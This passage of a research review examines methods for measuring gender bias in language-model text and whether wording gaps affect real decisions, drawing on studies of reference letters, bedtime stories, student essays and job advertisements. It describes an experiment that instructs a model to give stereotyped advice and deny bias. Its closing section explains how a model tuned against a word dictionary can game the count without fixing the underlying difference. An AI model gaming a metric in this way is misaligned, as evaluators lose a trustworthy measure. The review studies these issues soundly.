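Money and computing time are no longer strong reasons to use word counts alone. Pauli and colleagues paid about $1.15 to $1.30 to have 150 pairs of short texts compared in both orders with GPT-4o. At that price, comparing the roughly 31,000 pairs of bedtime stories would cost about $240 to $270, or somewhat more because the stories are longer. Wan and Chang trained their classifier in under 20 minutes on a single graphics card, and it scored 100 texts in under a minute.

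Word counts are easier to inspect than a language-model judge's decisions. They are also easier to repeat years later, because a company may change or withdraw the model behind a judge. An open model such as Qwen avoids that problem if the evaluator saves a copy.

For reference letters, it is sensible to combine a word count, as the fixed measure, with a language-model judge that compares matched pairs in both orders and with the gender cues swapped. Human readers should then check a random sample, and especially the pairs on which the count and the judge disagree.

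| Method | Cost | Transparency | Reproducibility | Use of context | Known failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word count | Almost nothing | High: every match is visible | Exact with the same list and settings | Little, apart from rules for negation | Ambiguous words, words about other people, deeds with no listed word |
| Valence score or VADER | Almost nothing | High: ratings and rules are public | Exact with the same version and formula | VADER adjusts for nearby words | Unpleasant topics, long texts, sensitivity to cut-offs |
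| Sentiment or regard classifier | Low | Low: hard to trace a score to words | Good with a saved model | Usually a sentence or short text | Its own gender bias, high scores for flattering stereotypes |
| Agency classifier | Low, after collecting labelled sentences | Low | Good with a saved model | Usually one sentence | Neutral sentences, text unlike its training data |
| Language-model judge | Under a cent per pair of short texts | Medium: criteria are public, but a stated reason may not explain the score | Good with a saved open model, uncertain with a hosted one | The whole text, or two texts together | Order of texts, gender cues, wording of the prompt, weak on competence |
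| Human readers | High: 60 hours for three people to read 400 pairs of stories | Medium: readers can give reasons | Limited: other readers may disagree | The whole text and general knowledge | Their own stereotypes, low agreement, small samples |

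## Whether differences in wording predict effects on people

Even consistent evidence from word counts, judges and readers that a model writes differently about women and men doesn't show that anyone is worse off. A measured gap can keep a woman from getting a job only if the model writes the same way in real use as it did in the test, the wording changes what a reader thinks of her, and the reader's opinion changes a decision. Researchers have studied these three links separately, so the evidence for predictive validity has to come from several kinds of text.

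### From a test to real use

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard test of gender and occupation with three tasks closer to real use. The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures how likely it is to continue with a male or female word. In the other tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of an imaginary user for product designers, or a short paragraph for someone learning English.

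They used 40 occupations and three metrics. For each occupation, m is the probability of a male word (or the share of texts about a man), and f is the same for women:

- neutrality = average of |m − f|
- skew = average of (m − f)
- stereotype = average of (stereotypical share − anti-stereotypical share)

A model that described every worker as a man would score 1 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype, because half of the occupations are mostly female. A model that described all nurses as women and all mechanics as men would score 1 on neutrality and stereotype and 0 on skew.

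The study covered nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, four of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the word probabilities that the standard test needs, so only seven models could be ranked on both kinds of test. The table gives the rank correlations between the standard test and each realistic task.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
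| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. But with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so even a fairly strong relationship would usually go undetected. The models also come from only two families. The result gives no support for relying on standard tests, but it doesn't prove that they are useless.

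Lum and colleagues also checked whether the standard test would pick the right model. It rated the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the least biased of the three sizes on every metric, and the realistic tasks agreed in three cases out of nine, exactly what guessing would achieve. Among all seven models, the standard test's choice was never the least biased on a realistic task. (For skew, they counted the most negative score as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would have won.)

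The realistic tasks didn't predict each other either. Across all nine models, the average rank correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. This result is more worrying for word counts, because it suggests that a gap found in reference letters may be of little use in predicting one in bedtime stories. The evidence is indirect, since these metrics measure which gender a model gives a worker, not how it describes the person.

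A word count on bedtime stories at least uses the kind of text a parent would receive. But real parents don't all use the same prompt template, and Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the variety of real prompts or any effect on people.

### From the model's text to the user's

People often edit a model's draft before anyone else reads it, and their edits could remove a bias or leave it in. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 123 undergraduates. Each student read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies described both leadership and helping others, and the male and female versions differed only in name and pronouns.

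One group wrote without AI. A second could use Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to avoid gender stereotypes. The third used the same model, but with a prompt in which men were described as naturally ambitious and women as naturally supportive, and the model was instructed to recommend stereotyped jobs and deny being biased.

Wan and Chang's agency classifier labelled each sentence, and the agency gap is the mean share of sentences labelled agentic in essays about men minus the mean share in essays about women. Hossain and colleagues also counted how often more than 60% of American workers in the recommended job share the graduate's gender.

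| Writer | Agency gap | Job fits the gender stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, neutral prompt | 0.019 | 35% |
| Model alone, biased prompt | 0.343 | 74% |
| Students without AI | 0.117 | 45% |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 0.032 | 39% |
| Students with the biased assistant | 0.242 | 71% |

The assistant's bias carried over into students' essays. When students used the biased assistant, 48% of the sentences in their essays about women were agentic, compared with 63% without AI and 64% with the neutral assistant. Essays about men changed much less.

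The abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls the agency gap with the biased assistant significantly larger than in both other groups. The published test compares all three groups at once, not in pairs. A rough calculation from the group results suggests that the gap was 0.125 larger with the biased assistant than with no AI, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.27, which includes zero. The difference between the biased and neutral assistants is clearer, at 0.21. There is no good evidence that the neutral assistant reduced the students' own bias, because the gap of 0.117 without AI is uncertain.

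None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported anything unusual. Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can internalize stereotypes without knowing it, but each student saw only one biography and so had no second essay for comparison. The students also knew that the AI had influenced their writing, and rated its influence at 3.9 out of 5. Some may have just kept the assistant's sentences, which would spread the bias without changing anyone's beliefs.

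The biased prompt was also extreme. Its gap of 0.343 is six to eight times the gaps that Wan and Chang found in Llama 3 8B with ordinary prompts. A small bias might have a proportionally small effect on what students write, or their own habits might outweigh it. The experiment can't show which would happen. Nor did anyone read the finished essays to judge the graduates.

### Communal words and hiring ratings

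The study people usually cite for the link between wording and a reader's judgement is the second half of the research on psychology letters. Madera and colleagues had six psychology professors rate how hireable the applicants seemed on a nine-point scale. Each professor read 100 letters that none of the others read and 25 that all six read. The letters had no names, and "he/she" replaced the pronouns, so the professors could react to the wording without knowing the applicant's gender.

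Letters with more communal language received lower ratings, with a standardized coefficient of −0.28 after controlling for publications, teaching and other parts of the CV. Agentic language had a coefficient of 0.09, which was not significant. A letter one standard deviation more communal than another scored about 0.3 points lower. Letters for women were about half a standard deviation more communal than letters for men, so this language would account for a difference of roughly 0.2 points between women and men.

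That figure holds only if the wording caused the lower ratings, and the researchers didn't vary the wording to test this. A referee may praise an applicant's kindness because the applicant has little research to praise. Applicants whose letters were more communal had fewer publications, and controlling for the number of papers doesn't control for their quality.

The communal score covers more than kind adjectives, because half of it comes from LIWC's social category, which also picks up topic words. The published correlations imply that a 500-word letter for a woman had, on average, about half a communal adjective and nearly four social words more than one for a man. The professors may therefore have been reacting to an applicant's research topic or to long passages about colleagues. Madera and colleagues also say they used the combined scores partly because these were more closely related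 to the ratings than the separate measures were. Choosing a measure that way tends to exaggerate the result.

The counts also did not closely match what readers noticed. Three coders rated how communal and how agentic each applicant sounded, and their ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the communal adjectives and 0.17 with the agentic ones.

Clark (2010), a political scientist, argued in a guest post on the blog *The Monkey Cage* that the study doesn't show that biased letters lead to biased ratings. In his reading, women's letters were less agentic, but agentic language didn't affect the ratings, while communal language affected the ratings but didn't differ by gender. His argument depends on how the regression multiplied the applicant's gender by the letter writer's. In such a model, the coefficient for one variable gives its effect when the other is zero. The writers' gender was coded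 1 or 2, so the coefficient for the applicant's gender would give its effect for a writer coded 0, a value no writer had.

Clark is right about the arithmetic, but the simple correlations in the same paper don't have this problem. They show significantly more communal language for women on both measures, and no significant gender difference in agentic adjectives. The link between gender and communal language therefore holds despite his criticism, but agentic language doesn't predict the ratings whichever analysis is used.

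Later work has mostly addressed different questions. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* used 624 letters and ratings from 305 professors, but it tested phrases that raise doubts about an applicant, so it doesn't replicate the communal result. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, analysed 12,000 letters for economists and found that women were more often described with "grindstone" terms, which stress hard work. The Fermilab and Cornell letters had no gender gap in communal wording that could have affected ratings.

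### From a rating to a decision

Even a 0.2-point difference in ratings can matter when few applicants are selected. Suppose ratings follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 1.4 found in the letter study, and communal wording lowers every woman's rating by 0.2. If one man and one woman of equal merit compete, the woman gets the higher rating 46% of the time. If a committee invites only applicants rated above a cut-off that 5% of the men pass, about 3.7% of equally good women pass it, roughly a quarter fewer.

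These figures are based on the assumptions that the wording is the cause and that the decision depends only on the letters, and both make the estimated effect larger. A real committee also sees the CV. Although the professors did not see it, their ratings correlated more strongly with the number of publications (0.46) than with communal language (−0.29).

A committee would also see the applicant's name, which could change how it reads the words. According to the theory behind the letter study, people may penalize women who don't seem communal. Removing "warm" and "caring" from Anna's letter might therefore help her with readers who don't know her gender but hurt her with readers who do. The masked letters can't show which effect would be larger.

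### Experiments on job advertisements

Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) wrote two versions of advertisements for the same jobs, one with masculine words such as "dominant" and "competitive" and one with feminine words such as "supportive". In one experiment, 63 women and 33 men each rated the appeal of six advertisements on a seven-point scale. Women rated the masculine versions 4.16 and the feminine ones 4.50. Men rated the masculine versions higher (4.61 against 4.22), but that difference was not quite significant.

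In another experiment, about 120 women each read one of two job advertisements for an estate agent. The women rated the appeal of the masculine version at 3.86 and the feminine version at 4.34, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Readers of both versions thought they had the skills for the job, but those who read the masculine version expected to fit in less well at the company.

The gap in masculine wording between the two experimental versions was about 30 times the gap in real advertisements. Masculine words made up an average of 8.4% of the masculine versions and 0.15% of the feminine ones. In the 493 real advertisements that Gaucher and colleagues collected, the average was 0.97% for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% for female-dominated ones. If the effect shrank in proportion, the real gap would change a job's appeal by less than 0.02 points out of seven.

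Gaucher and colleagues reply that job seekers read dozens of advertisements, so the total exposure is comparable. This exposure could discourage someone from a whole field over time, but it doesn't make any one advertisement less attractive than the next, and the experiments tested only immediate reactions.

In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Castilla and Rho (2023) report that gendered wording had negligible effects on real job seekers. They analysed 296,000 American job postings and 487,000 job seekers, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women*. Wording that was one standard deviation more feminine was associated with a 0.3% rise in the probability that a woman, compared with a man, would inquire. They then randomly showed about 1,500 people a masculine, feminine or neutral version of a posting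 for a real part-time job, and the wording had no significant effect on whether women applied.

He and Kang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity*. UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads* describes an earlier version of their research. At a large Canadian employer, women made up 41% of applicants when an advertisement had less masculine wording than average, and 34% when it had more. An investment firm then let the researchers remove the gendered words from an advertisement it ran every month, and the proportion of women relative to men rose by 4%.

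Cheryan and Muragishi (2025), in *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process*, consider the use of live advertisements a significant strength, since laboratory effects don't always occur outside the laboratory. But the firm's result compares 22 months before the change with 10 months after it, and other things may have changed in that time. The 41% and 34% could partly reflect the effect of a workforce's make-up on the wording of its advertisements. *Language in job advertisements*, which draws on 28.6 million British advertisements, finds that each affects the other.

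Castilla and Rho's null result is more convincing for the one job they studied because they used random assignment, but that job was a part-time research post, which may not put women off the way an investment firm does. Either way, the effects outside the laboratory are small or uncertain.

### What size of difference matters

No study here establishes a size of word-count gap in generated text that harms anyone. The closest evidence comes from these comparisons:

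| Texts | Difference in wording | Response | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented job advertisements | About 8% masculine words against almost none | Appeal to women 0.48 points lower out of 7 | About 30 times the gap in real advertisements |
| Real job postings | One standard deviation in femininity | 0.3% change in women's inquiries relative to men's | Wording not randomly assigned |
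| Recommendation letters | Half a standard deviation in communal language | About 0.2 points out of 9 | Wording not varied, mixed with topic |
| Student essays | Agency gap of 0.343 in the model's own essays | Agency gap of 0.242 in the students' | Extreme prompt, no readers |

None of these gives a threshold that an evaluator could apply to a log-rate ratio. The bedtime stories differed by one agency word in every two stories, and that study didn't test effects on children. The gap could matter to a child who hears a story every night for years, but no measurement supports or refutes this.

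An experiment could supply the missing number for reference letters. Researchers would take generated letters, vary only the communal and agentic wording by the amount that models actually produce, and randomly assign a version to each reader. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.4, they would need about 770 readers per version:

readers per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.2/1.4)² ≈ 770

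The experiment should include versions with the name visible. A second experiment, with much larger differences in wording, would show whether the response grows in proportion. Until someone runs the first, an evaluator can report the size of a gap but has no basis for saying whether it harms applicants.

### Why equal counts can leave a difference in place

A developer might still remove the gap by tuning the model until its dictionary counts are equal. But the dictionary lists only some of the ways to describe an agentic person. Suppose men's letters contain ten listed agentic words and ten unlisted descriptions, such as "rebuilt the laboratory", and women's letters contain six of each before tuning. The table shows two ways tuning could close the gap.

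| Per letter | Men | Women before | Women, listed words added | Women, listed words swapped in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed words | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Unlisted descriptions | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Gap in the count | | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gap in the total | | 40% | 20% | 40% |

In the last column, the model has replaced a woman's achievements with adjectives from the list, which probably makes her letter worse. The tuning has also made the measure unreliable. Listed words used to be a sign that a letter described an agentic person, because the two tended to appear together. A model rewarded for the words alone can use them without describing such a person.

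If the list contained both "brilliant" and "hard-working", a model could also have a gap of zero while calling men brilliant and women hard-working, the "grindstone" pattern from the economics letters.

None of these studies tuned a model against a warmth or agency dictionary and then had people compare the texts, so direct evidence is missing. The student-writing study comes closest, though it changed the prompt rather than the training. With the neutral prompt, the model's agency gap almost disappeared, and it recommended male-dominated jobs in 67.5% of essays about men and the same share of essays about women. Female-dominated jobs made up less than 3% for either gender. The model therefore treated men and women equally, but it strongly favored male-dominated jobs for both, which the agency score could not detect.

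In *Towards gender-inclusive job postings*, Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues (2022) ran four commercial tools for rewording job advertisements on about 160,000 advertisements. The tools draw on the same psychological research but differ in how they assess the risk of excluding applicants, so an advertisement edited to pass one may still fail another.

A developer who tunes a model against one dictionary should keep a second dictionary, with few words in common, out of the training. If the gap closes on the first but stays open on the second, the model has only learned to change how it uses the words on the first list. Readers should also compare letters from before and after the tuning, with the gender hidden, because a model can learn to avoid the words in both dictionaries and still write about James's achievements while mostly using adjectives to describe Anna.
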